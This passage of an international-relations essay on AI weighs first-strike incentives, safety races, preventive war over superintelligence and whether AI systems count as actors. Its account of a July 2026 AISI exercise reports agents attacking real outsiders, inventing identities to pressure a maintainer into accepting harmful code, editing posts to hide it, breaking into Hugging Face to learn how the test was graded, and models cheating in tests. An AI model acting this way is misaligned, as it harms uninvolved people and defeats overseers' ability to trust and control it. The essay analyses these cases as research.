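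Being able to track an enemy's hidden weapons makes striking first more attractive because it reduces the retaliation. Suppose a government loses 100 if the enemy strikes first, and 95 if it strikes first itself but the enemy's hidden weapons survive. Leaders who wanted only to minimise their losses would strike first only if they thought an enemy attack more than 95 per cent likely, which they hardly ever would. If tracking cut the loss from retaliation to 30, they would strike at any likelihood above 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to attack too, and that raises the first government's estimate of the likelihood of an enemy attack. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

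Few leaders would start a nuclear war based on a calculation like this, and countries can adapt by building decoys, moving their launchers more often or using AI to work out how an enemy would search. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. But a government can worry about its submarines without proof that they are exposed, because a rival that had learned to track them would keep quiet about it.

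### Less time to decide

On 29 July 1914 the Tsar, hoping to frighten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany, ordered only part of the Russian army to mobilise. The army had no plan for this, and his generals protested that it would wreck the timetables for a full mobilisation. The next afternoon he gave in and ordered the full mobilisation. Germany declared war two days later.

AI could put governments in a similar position by speeding up military operations. If one side's forces can choose targets and attack within seconds, a rival may lose its own forces while waiting for people to approve each response. Each government might prefer that everyone kept people in charge, yet fear being the only one to do so.

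Computer networks give governments another reason to move early. The best way to learn what a rival is planning may be to get inside its systems before a crisis begins. A rival that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell whether its purpose is spying or attack. Specialists call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a widespread worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would make the dilemma worse.

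Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes, although extra time helps only if somebody uses it well. The 2024 article *How cyberspace affects international relations* describes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. China had moved its embassy, but the American military's database did not have the new address. Staff reviewed the target list but missed the error because they relied on the database. An AI working from the same database could have made the same mistake much faster and about many more buildings.

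Faster analysis, however, can give leaders more time. A system that recognises a false alarm in two minutes instead of ten leaves them eight more minutes to decide what to do. The danger therefore comes mainly from faster attacks and responses, and governments can reduce it by slowing those down or making it easier to talk to each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

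### Cutting corners to keep up

The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake were worried about competitors and their own jobs. Companies and armies that build AI face the same temptation to skip safety measures that slow them down.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a model worth 100 to whoever finishes first. Each can skip a round of safety tests. Skipping raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent if its rival still tests, but also raises its chance of a disaster from 1 to 3 per cent, and a disaster would cost the company 500. If both test, each can expect

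0.5 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 45.

If only one company skips testing, it can expect 70 − 15 = 55, while its careful rival gets 30 − 5 = 25. If both skip, each gets 50 − 15 = 35. Each company does better by skipping whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had tested. These figures exclude the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

People in the AI industry describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Two months later, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks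 of AI more acute.

Competition does not explain all the corner-cutting. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights. Because none of those flights had ended in disaster, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Although Boeing was trying to keep up with Airbus, NASA had no commercial rival, so an AI company could come to accept risks in the same way even without competitors.

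That part of the problem belongs to the second image, along with badly run ministries and armies. A race between companies in one country belongs there too, since a legislature could stop it. A race belongs to the international system only when the competitors answer to different governments.

### Preventive war over superintelligence

If the first country to build a superintelligence could use it to disarm or outgrow its rivals, the rivals would have reason to stop it beforehand. The leading country could promise, even sincerely, to share the benefits and leave the others alone, but nobody could punish it later for breaking the promise. This is an unusually severe form of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. The rivals might even welcome superintelligence if they could be sure of getting a share of the wealth.

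Suppose two countries each hold half of everything worth having. One is a year away from a superintelligence, which will give it a 50 per cent chance of taking the other's half. An attack on its data centres now would have an 80 per cent chance of preventing this. On average, attacking saves the threatened country

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2,

which is two-fifths of what it has. It gains by attacking if the war would cost it less than that.

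A state could easily lose more in a war against a nuclear power, and the history of great powers is fairly reassuring. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew the monopoly would end, and the mathematician John von Neumann urged a preventive war, but they didn't attack the Soviet Union. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet comparison is imperfect because a Soviet bomb would end an American advantage, whereas a superintelligence might end rival states' independence.

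Sabotaging a rival's AI project would take fewer resources than going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for dominance through AI should expect rivals to disable its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They hope this threat will deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. The threat would work best if governments knew how close their rivals were to succeeding. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms are running inside it, and companies may keep their best models to themselves. A government might therefore attack a project that was years from success, or fail to notice one that was nearly finished.

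A country could calm its rivals by building an AI that refused to help anyone subjugate other states. The remedy would then lie in the AI's disposition, even though the danger came from anarchy. But foreign governments would need a way to check that the refusal was real and that nobody could later train it away.

### Processes that survive a change of actors

In the cases so far, a few powerful governments or companies still make the important decisions, but some writers on AI describe dangers in which hardly anyone's decision matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. This definition extends Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test from people to machines. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly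 because addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process". A process is "agent-agnostic" if it doesn't much matter who carries it out, and "robust" if changing one participant's behaviour would not stop it. In his main story, companies automate their management and begin trading mostly with one another. They become so fast and complicated that nobody can tell whether they still benefit people. Boards and regulators hesitate to intervene because business is booming. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and farmland. Critch then retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and the outcome is the same.

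The two versions of Critch's story, which end the same way, illustrate the argument but are not evidence that real economies would behave like this. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that AI systems in the story fail the people they work for. A loyal AI manager would presumably warn its shareholders before their water ran out. If he is right, better alignment could prevent the disaster, provided that enough companies adopted it. One company's reform would not be enough, just as one hunter's cooperation is not enough in the stag hunt.

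*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, and companies need workers and customers. These reasons weaken as AI takes over the work. A government that raises its revenue from automated companies could resemble an oil state, which can ignore its people. Citizens would still have votes, but automated companies could fund lobbying and produce most of what citizens read.

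The coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe require someone who wants to seize power. The replacement of workers and officials by AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without such a person or a sudden leap in AI capability, because each replacement may be sensible in itself. International competition makes the process harder to stop, since a country that kept people in jobs that machines did better would grow poorer and weaker than its rivals. Their main concern is loss of human control, but the process could also make war more likely, because a state that needed neither its citizens' service nor their taxes would have less reason to seek the consent that Kant relied on to restrain war.

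The argument is weakest on timing. For years, people would still have most of the power and could see what was happening. They could tax automated companies or reserve some public offices for humans. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that losses in one area make it harder to resist in others, which is plausible but hard to measure in advance.

### What a six-week delay would change

Amodei takes nearly the opposite view to Critch's, writing that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls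 for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

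The estimate that Anthropic's delay hardly changed when dangerous capabilities would arrive supports the structural view less than it seems to. Anthropic, a leading company, delayed only one training run while its other research went on, and the small estimate may owe more to that research than to anything its competitors would do. A better test of whether one company matters would be to estimate what would happen if it halted everything. The estimate also leaves out how dangerous the capabilities are when they arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, the delay could make the world considerably safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

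Another of Anthropic's choices would have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland reports that keeping this up while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

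The number of rivals sets a limit on what one company can achieve, however thoroughly it stops. If the leader is two months ahead and halts completely for six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives six weeks later than it would have. If the leader halts for six months, the model arrives only two months later, because the second company builds it. In general the delay is the shorter of two periods,

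the length of the halt or the length of the lead,

provided the rival neither speeds up nor slows down in response. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimates of the leads. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So one American company could buy a few months, and all of them together perhaps a year. Anything longer would require China's agreement. Lifland thinks that many years of slower progress are needed to make the risk very small, and therefore that an international agreement probably is too.

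In a comment on the same post, RogerDearnaley explained why a company worried about AI might still keep building it. If the company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome when it builds AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when someone else does, it will conclude that stopping alone would make matters worse. Several companies can believe this at once, and each will keep racing for the sake of safety, although at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

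Amodei answers that rivals do respond to a good example. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this works for delays as well as for smaller reforms, one company's choice matters more than the calculation implies. But this is his own account of his company's influence, and a rival gives up much less by copying a safety report than by delaying six weeks.

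### Waltz's objection

Waltz could have accepted most of these mechanisms and still denied that AI was structural. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he distinguished changes of the international system from changes in it. He placed big improvements in transport, communication and weapons at the unit level, even though they strongly affect how states deal with one another. He thought nuclear weapons might be the greatest such change in history. But states still had to look after themselves, so the system remained anarchic and nuclear weapons were not part of its structure.

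Waltz argued that even if every state became democratic, the system would remain anarchic, because changes inside states do not transform its structure "however widespread the changes may be." By that reasoning, the structure would also stay the same if every government adopted AI.

AI could still change the structure in Waltz's sense by changing the number of great powers. If only the United States and China could afford the best systems, other powers might fall so far behind that the world returned to two great powers. If one country had a superintelligence, it might become the only great power, and if it went on to rule the rest, anarchy would end. An AI that itself became a great power would add one more. In each case AI would bring about the new structure without being part of it, just as coal and steel helped to make Germany a great power in the nineteenth century without becoming part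 of the structure of the European system.

The objection creates a problem for Waltz himself. MacDonald (2018), in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?*, traces how Waltz's view of nuclear weapons changed. In 1979 Waltz credited the long peace between the superpowers mainly to there being only two of them, with nuclear weapons as a secondary support. Soon afterwards he began to describe nuclear weapons as the greatest force for peace in the world. He later relied on them to explain why the Soviet Union could collapse, and the number of great powers change, without a great war. But if something at the unit level can keep the peace whatever the number of great powers, the structure of the system explains much less than his theory implies.

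Waltz replied that the peace comes from deterrence, which is a relationship between states and depends on how nuclear weapons are distributed among them. It therefore counts as structural even though the weapons do not. MacDonald isn't satisfied, because no nuclear powers have fought a major war with each other, however secure or insecure their forces were. Mere possession seems to have been enough. (The Kargil War was a small one.)

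Waltz's reply goes further than he needed, because it also implies that AI could cause structural change. If deterrence is structural because it is a relationship of mutual vulnerability, then a technology that lets one side escape that vulnerability, such as AI that could find every submarine, changes something structural. MacDonald's point is more reassuring. If possessing nuclear weapons is enough to deter, better tracking may matter less than first-strike calculations suggest.

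### Wider ideas of structure

Other theorists have made room for technology by adding a category between the structure and the units. In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little called this category interaction capacity, meaning how far and how easily states can reach one another with goods, messages and armies. In 1450 the rulers of Spain and the Incas had no common government, but they weren't part of one international system, because neither knew the other existed. Ships capable of crossing the Atlantic later brought them into one system, though nothing in Waltz's definition of structure had changed.

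The comparison between AI and those ships is limited, because governments can already reach each other almost instantly. AI mainly changes how quickly they can understand and act on the information they receive. The concept of interaction capacity covers shorter decision times fairly well, but it has little to do with preventive war.

The structural modifiers Glenn Snyder proposed in 1996 are a better fit. *How cyberspace affects international relations* sets two requirements for a modifier. It must alter the effects of anarchy and the balance of power without changing either, and it must affect at least several states, though not all equally. An ocean is a simple example because it makes invasion harder without making any state peaceful. Nuclear weapons qualify because they affect even countries that don't have them. The article argues that cyberspace is also a structural modifier and suggests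 that the approach may extend to AI.

AI that exposes hidden missiles meets both requirements, because it makes anarchy more frightening for every nuclear power and the allies that rely on it. Faster warfare also meets both. Two companies in California that skip their safety tests do not, because the pressure on them comes from a market inside one country. Preventive war over superintelligence needs no new category, because the attacker fears a change in the distribution of capabilities, which is already part of Waltz's structure.

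Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, points out that world politics also affects how fast technology changes. This is an important difference between AI and an ocean. Rivalry between governments can speed up the development of AI, which may then sharpen the rivalry. Since governments helped to create this modifier, they may also be able to change it. An arms-control agreement, for example, could slow both AI development and the rivalry.

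The modifier category may be too broad, since oil prices, epidemics and the printing press have also affected many states without ending anarchy. The cyberspace article claims only that it is useful to think of cyberspace as a modifier, not that it is one. That claim is easy to accept, but it can't settle a dispute over where the main cause of a war lies.

Daniel Deudney goes further. In *Bounding Power* (2007), as quoted in an essay published by E-International Relations, he complains that people treat technologies as "just our handy tools". In his theory, the danger of anarchy depends on how much harm people can do to each other and how quickly. Two towns that can barely hurt each other may get by without a common government, but they need one if each acquires artillery that could flatten the other in an afternoon. Deudney thought nuclear weapons had put the whole world in the position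 of the towns with artillery.

Deudney's theory is the most promising way to treat AI as part of the international system's structure, because it explains why the same anarchy could be tolerable in one century and disastrous in the next. Waltz's definition of structure can't explain this, since it includes only the presence of anarchy. But Deudney's theory also makes the problem harder to solve. If AI makes anarchy itself too dangerous, the remedy is some authority over states, which Waltz thought unattainable.

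Donnelly would discard Waltz's definition. He tests it on Hobbes's state of nature, on societies of foragers who eat what they find the same day, and on systems of great powers, and finds it describes none of them well. Great powers stand above other states and perform functions that the others do not. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can each veto its resolutions. Donnelly also thinks polarity describes the distribution of power poorly, because counting great powers is like counting billionaires to describe the distribution of wealth.

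If Donnelly is right, AI's failure to fit Waltz's definition doesn't count much against the structural view. It doesn't support the view either, because a better account of structure might still leave technology out. Anyone who wants to include technology has to show what it explains.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing states, since AI tracking should not affect them all equally. Missile trucks on a few known roads are probably easier to find than submarines in deep water. If tracking matters, governments that depend on such trucks should put their forces on alert earlier in a crisis than they used to, while governments with well-hidden submarines should change less. Leaders' personalities and states' constitutions would not predict that pattern.

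## Whether an AI system is an actor, and which thing counts as one

The structural placement does not require AI to be an actor. A government whose missile trucks have become easy to find has no reason to care whether the AI that finds them has aims of its own, and the argument would be the same if AI were only a better kind of radar. Most of the case for placing AI inside the state does not require an actor either, since a badly organised filing system can also change what a ministry decides. The other two placements do require one, because a radar has no temperament to compare with a general's and nobody can negotiate with it.

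### Beliefs, goals and the power to act

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives three conditions for what he calls an intentional agent. It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. For example, a driver who wants to get home and believes the bridge is closed meets these conditions by taking another road. The conditions do not include consciousness or a body.

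A thermostat meets all three conditions if they are read loosely, since it registers the temperature, has a setting and turns on the boiler. List therefore also uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which asks whether treating something as an agent helps to explain and predict what it does. A thermostat's wiring diagram explains and predicts its behaviour better than treating it as an agent does. Nobody could work out a strong chess program's next move from its circuits, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can predict that it won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it.

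List first developed this reasoning for organised groups. He argues that a company's wish for higher profits is more than shorthand for its managers' wishes, because economists can't explain what companies do without treating them as pursuing goals. He adds that scholars who modelled the Cold War as a game treated the two superpowers the same way. If the best available theories have to treat something as having aims, that is a provisional reason to think it has them, much as physicists accept gravity because they can't do without it.

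He even suggests that organised groups are a special case of artificial intelligence. Waltz's main actor, the state, has no brain or feelings either. Anyone who accepts that states act but wants to keep AI out of Waltz's scheme on principle therefore needs a better reason than that people made it and it isn't conscious.

A company, however, acts only through people, any of whom may refuse an order, leak it or resign, so it always contains somebody who might answer for what it did. There may be no such person in an AI agent, which can carry out a long series of steps without human involvement.

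### Blame and explanation

Some international relations scholars conclude that today's machines are only tools, because they are not moral agents. A moral agent can understand a duty, weigh its reasons, foresee likely results and act on what it decides. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that humans meet this standard despite their limited knowledge, rationality and independence. States and other formal institutions can meet it too, because they have procedures for deliberating and acting on their decisions.

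On this view, current AI lacks reflexive autonomy, the capacity to examine its own aims and reasons and change course as a result. A targeting system may choose among a thousand targets without evaluating whether it should be choosing targets at all. The practical worry is that governments will forget this. A minister who can blame an unjust attack on a machine has shifted to it a duty of restraint that the minister could have fulfilled but the machine could not.

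That is a good argument about blame, but something can help explain a war without being to blame for it. Suppose a guard dog bites a postman but ignores the milkman. The owner is liable, but an account that mentioned only the owner would leave out what the dog took each man for and what it was guarding, which help explain why it bit one and not the other. Similarly, if an AI mistook an exercise for an invasion and was trying to protect a fleet, those facts belong in the explanation of the war, whoever is to blame.

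List also distinguishes the two kinds of agency and calls moral agency the more demanding. He would have regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were built to be moral agents, or if some arrangement transferred liability for what they do.

### Why AI might add no new actor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a stronger version of the tool view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier general technologies such as electricity. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each happens at its own pace, so they expect the large effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising it. They think the usual idea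 of superintelligence is incoherent.

The argument would apply to war roughly as follows. After a laboratory announces a new system, an army's officers have to buy it, test it, write rules for it and train people to use it before they connect it to missiles. At every stage, somebody can limit what the system may do. If it later contributes to a war, the useful questions are who connected it, who gave it authority and who stopped watching it, and counting the AI as an actor wouldn't answer any of them.

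This version is compatible with an AI meeting List's conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a system has goals and still say that those goals come from people, who can withdraw them. Similarly, a hired driver chooses the route, but historians would learn little from the driver about why the passenger went to Vienna.

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in their newsletter in May 2026, stressing that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They recommended spreading defences across society instead of relying on limits on who can get powerful models. The actors in that essay are still human. By September, several AI agents under test had attacked real computer systems. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that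 hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) presented their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. The safety researchers had largely seen these events as a crisis of alignment. Someone who saw AI purely as an instrument would side with the cybersecurity specialists, so a middle ground seems to leave some room for the model's own conduct.

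Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides many of the important issues.

### The incident of July 2026

The best-documented case for testing these views comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI ran a standard security exercise 122 times with seven models, asking AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across ten of those runs, that agents took against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

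In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

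Much of this fits the instrument view. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules. No one was watching the runs as they happened. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thought several otherwise different incidents shared this lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Once AISI noticed, it shut everything down within about an hour. People were in control in the sense that they could end the episode when they looked, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days.

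These arrangements explain why the attack was possible. In Waltz's terms they are permissive causes, and they were in place for every model, but the five other models made no such attack in 44 runs. Nobody at AISI wanted or suggested the attack. To explain why the agent edited its earlier posts after the challenge, we have to say that it had a goal, getting the code accepted, and a belief, that someone was suspicious, and that it acted on both. By List's conditions, Mythos 5 was an agent for as long as the task lasted.

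### Changing what the model knew

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack might have been an honest mistake that better information should have prevented. Such a mistake is possible. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

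Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the idea at AISI by replaying the worst case. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

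The clarifications changed the model's answers. After about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. They did not change its conduct. With all 16 in place, it went on with the attack in every one of 25 runs. Only when the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack did it usually stop, and even then it continued in 3 runs out of 25. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.)

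An honest mistake can't explain these results. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model kept giving bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model proceed. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions allowed them to finish the task. Human planners in a defence ministry reason the same way when they decide that the enemy has no reserves because their plan would fail if it did.

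The gap between the model's answers and its conduct has at least two possible explanations. The model may have understood the harm but cared more about finishing the task. Or it may have no single set of beliefs, so that a direct question draws on one set of trained habits and a long task draws on another. The researchers lean towards the second explanation but lack the information about training needed to confirm it. If they are right, Mythos 5 is a less unified agent than List's conditions suggest, and good answers from a system acting as an adviser are again weak evidence of how it will behave as a delegate.

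This gives some support to scholars who deny that machines are moral agents. Mythos 5 could state the objection to what it was doing, but the objection did not change what it did, which is close to what a lack of reflexive autonomy means. People also do things they admit are wrong, but it would be worrying if a person did so in 25 cases out of 25.

Defenders of the instrument view can point out that a plain order worked far better than any number of facts, and that AISI concluded the agent had acted to complete the task it was given. But people chose the goal and not the means, and in a crisis the means may start the war. If a government tells an AI to keep a strait open and the AI does so by disabling the other side's radar, an explanation that stops at the government's order leaves out the act that the other side responded to.

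All this evidence comes from security exercises, and the replays start from a single moment in a single run. It also relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The evidence is enough to count the AI as an actor in the sense of the first image. It doesn't support treating AI as a unit, because AISI could take away any resources Mythos 5 had within an hour.

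### Weights, copies, teams and companies

If we say that "Mythos 5" attacked the project, it is still unclear what the name refers to. The question doesn't arise with a general, because the character, the memory and the ability to sign the order are all in one body, but in an AI they can be separate.

An AI system's character comes from its weights. Järviniemi and colleagues ran several models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. (Some of the improvement may be illusory, because the newer model more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.) A difference that large suggests that the weights are responsible, and blaming them is a first-image explanation, like blaming a ruler's temperament. But weights on a disk have no beliefs about the South China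 Sea and can't do anything there, so they are more like a general's upbringing than the general.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users then interact. On this account, the character is narrower than the weights, which can also produce other characters. The account also favours the first image, and it would explain how one set of weights could behave like two different people if something in a crisis brought out another character.

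A single running copy meets all of List's conditions, since it has a picture of its situation, a task and the tools to pursue it. The weights alone can't explain why a particular run went wrong, because all 43 runs of Mythos 5 used the same model and in 34 of them it kept within the exercise. The explanation also has to include what that copy had tried and seen. The running copy is the best match for the individual decision-maker of Waltz's first image, though an odd one, since it may exist for only an afternoon and leave no memory behind.

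Whether all the copies together make one actor depends on how they are organised. List denies that pedestrians on a street are a group agent, and he says the same of workers on strike, whose cooperation can be explained by what each of them wants. Copies of a model working in different ministries, unaware of each other, are like the pedestrians, except that they have the same dispositions. AISI did see the beginnings of coordination when one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. List would probably still class these agents with the strikers. If copies shared information and divided up work so thoroughly that stopping any one of them made no difference, only the aims of the whole would explain what they did. The unit placement requires an actor of this kind, with resources of its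 own.

A team of different models is easier to place. One might collect intelligence, another draft plans and a third look for mistakes, as the sections of a general staff do. Such a team could be a group agent even if its members constantly disagreed, because List requires only that the behaviour of the whole make sense as the pursuit of goals. But the ministry decides who reports to whom and who can stop a plan, so a faulty team is a fault in the state's internal make-up and favours the second image. (Researchers have begun to study whether such teams behave worse than single agents.)

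The last candidate is the developer together with its model. In a separate analysis of cheating in its security tests, AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that across developers the more capable models did not cheat more. It inferred that this behaviour depends largely on how a company trains its model. The company can also change every copy at once with an update, which no copy can do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this candidate most easily, since everybody already recognises a company with a product as an actor. This candidate favours the second image as long as a government can replace its supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but would favour the unit placement if a company and its model could together resist a government.

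These candidates are compatible because they explain different things. The running copy explains why an attack happened on a particular day, while the weights explain why such attacks are more common with one model than with another. But a government that picks the wrong candidate will waste its effort, for example by switching off the copy that misbehaved while a thousand others with the same tendencies keep running.

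### Two capitals with one adviser

The choice also affects the arithmetic of a crisis. Suppose two rival capitals each consult an AI adviser, and each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly urging a strike. If the advisers are separate actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 per cent,

and the chance that both do is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that both capitals run the same model and that it errs in both places or in neither. The chance that at least one adviser errs is then 10 per cent, and so is the chance that both do.

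Real cases would probably fall in between. If *c* is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the chance that both advisers err is (1 + 9*c*) per cent, and the chance that at least one does is (19 − 9*c*) per cent.

| Relation between the errors | At least one adviser errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*c* = 0) | 19% | 1% |
| Partly shared (*c* = 0.5) | 14.5% | 5.5% |
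| Always together (*c* = 1) | 10% | 10% |

Sharing a model can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how the war would start. If one side's mistaken strike is enough, sharing a model nearly halves the risk. If war starts only when both sides have a false alarm, sharing a model makes it ten times as likely. The fictional war in the South China Sea, in which each side's machine misread the other, was closer to the second case. The contrast grows with more governments. If nine governments have independent advisers, each with a 10 per cent chance of erring, the chance that at least one adviser errs is 61 per cent, but the chance that all nine do is one in a billion. With a single shared model, both chances are 10 per cent.

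Two capitals using the same weights would not necessarily make the same mistakes. They would give the model different intelligence reports and instructions, and Mythos 5 behaved very differently from one run to another in AISI's tests. The last row of the table is therefore an extreme case.

If the errors are independent, it makes sense to count two advisers and examine each one's temperament or each ministry's procedures, in line with Waltz's first and second images. If the errors are shared, the two copies behave like one cause acting in two places, which looks more like a condition of the system that both governments face. This condition is unusual because one company could remove it with an update. A bad update could also make things worse everywhere on the same day. If it doubled the model's error rate, the chance of both governments erring together would rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

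Either government could also switch to an unrelated model of the same quality, which would cut the chance of a joint error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A danger that one party can largely remove by acting differently is not structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. But a government may not know which model its rival uses, and changing supplier helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models from both Anthropic and OpenAI whether the maintainer was real, all of them gave some invalid arguments, and every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

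## Whether AI behaviour in conflict comes from the model or the situation

Which model a government buys hardly matters if every model would push it towards the same mistake. Researchers can test whether the model matters by rerunning a simulated crisis with a different one, which historians can't do with the Kaiser in July 1914. If swapping the model changes the outcome, that supports a first-image explanation. If changing the situation changes the outcome whichever model is used, that supports a third-image explanation. Researchers can also test the second image by keeping the model and the task the same and changing only how copies of the model work together.

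### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

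On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, which could be a lie, and then chose its action. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000. A tactical nuclear strike (a limited strike against a military target) scored 450, and a nuclear threat against cities scored 850.

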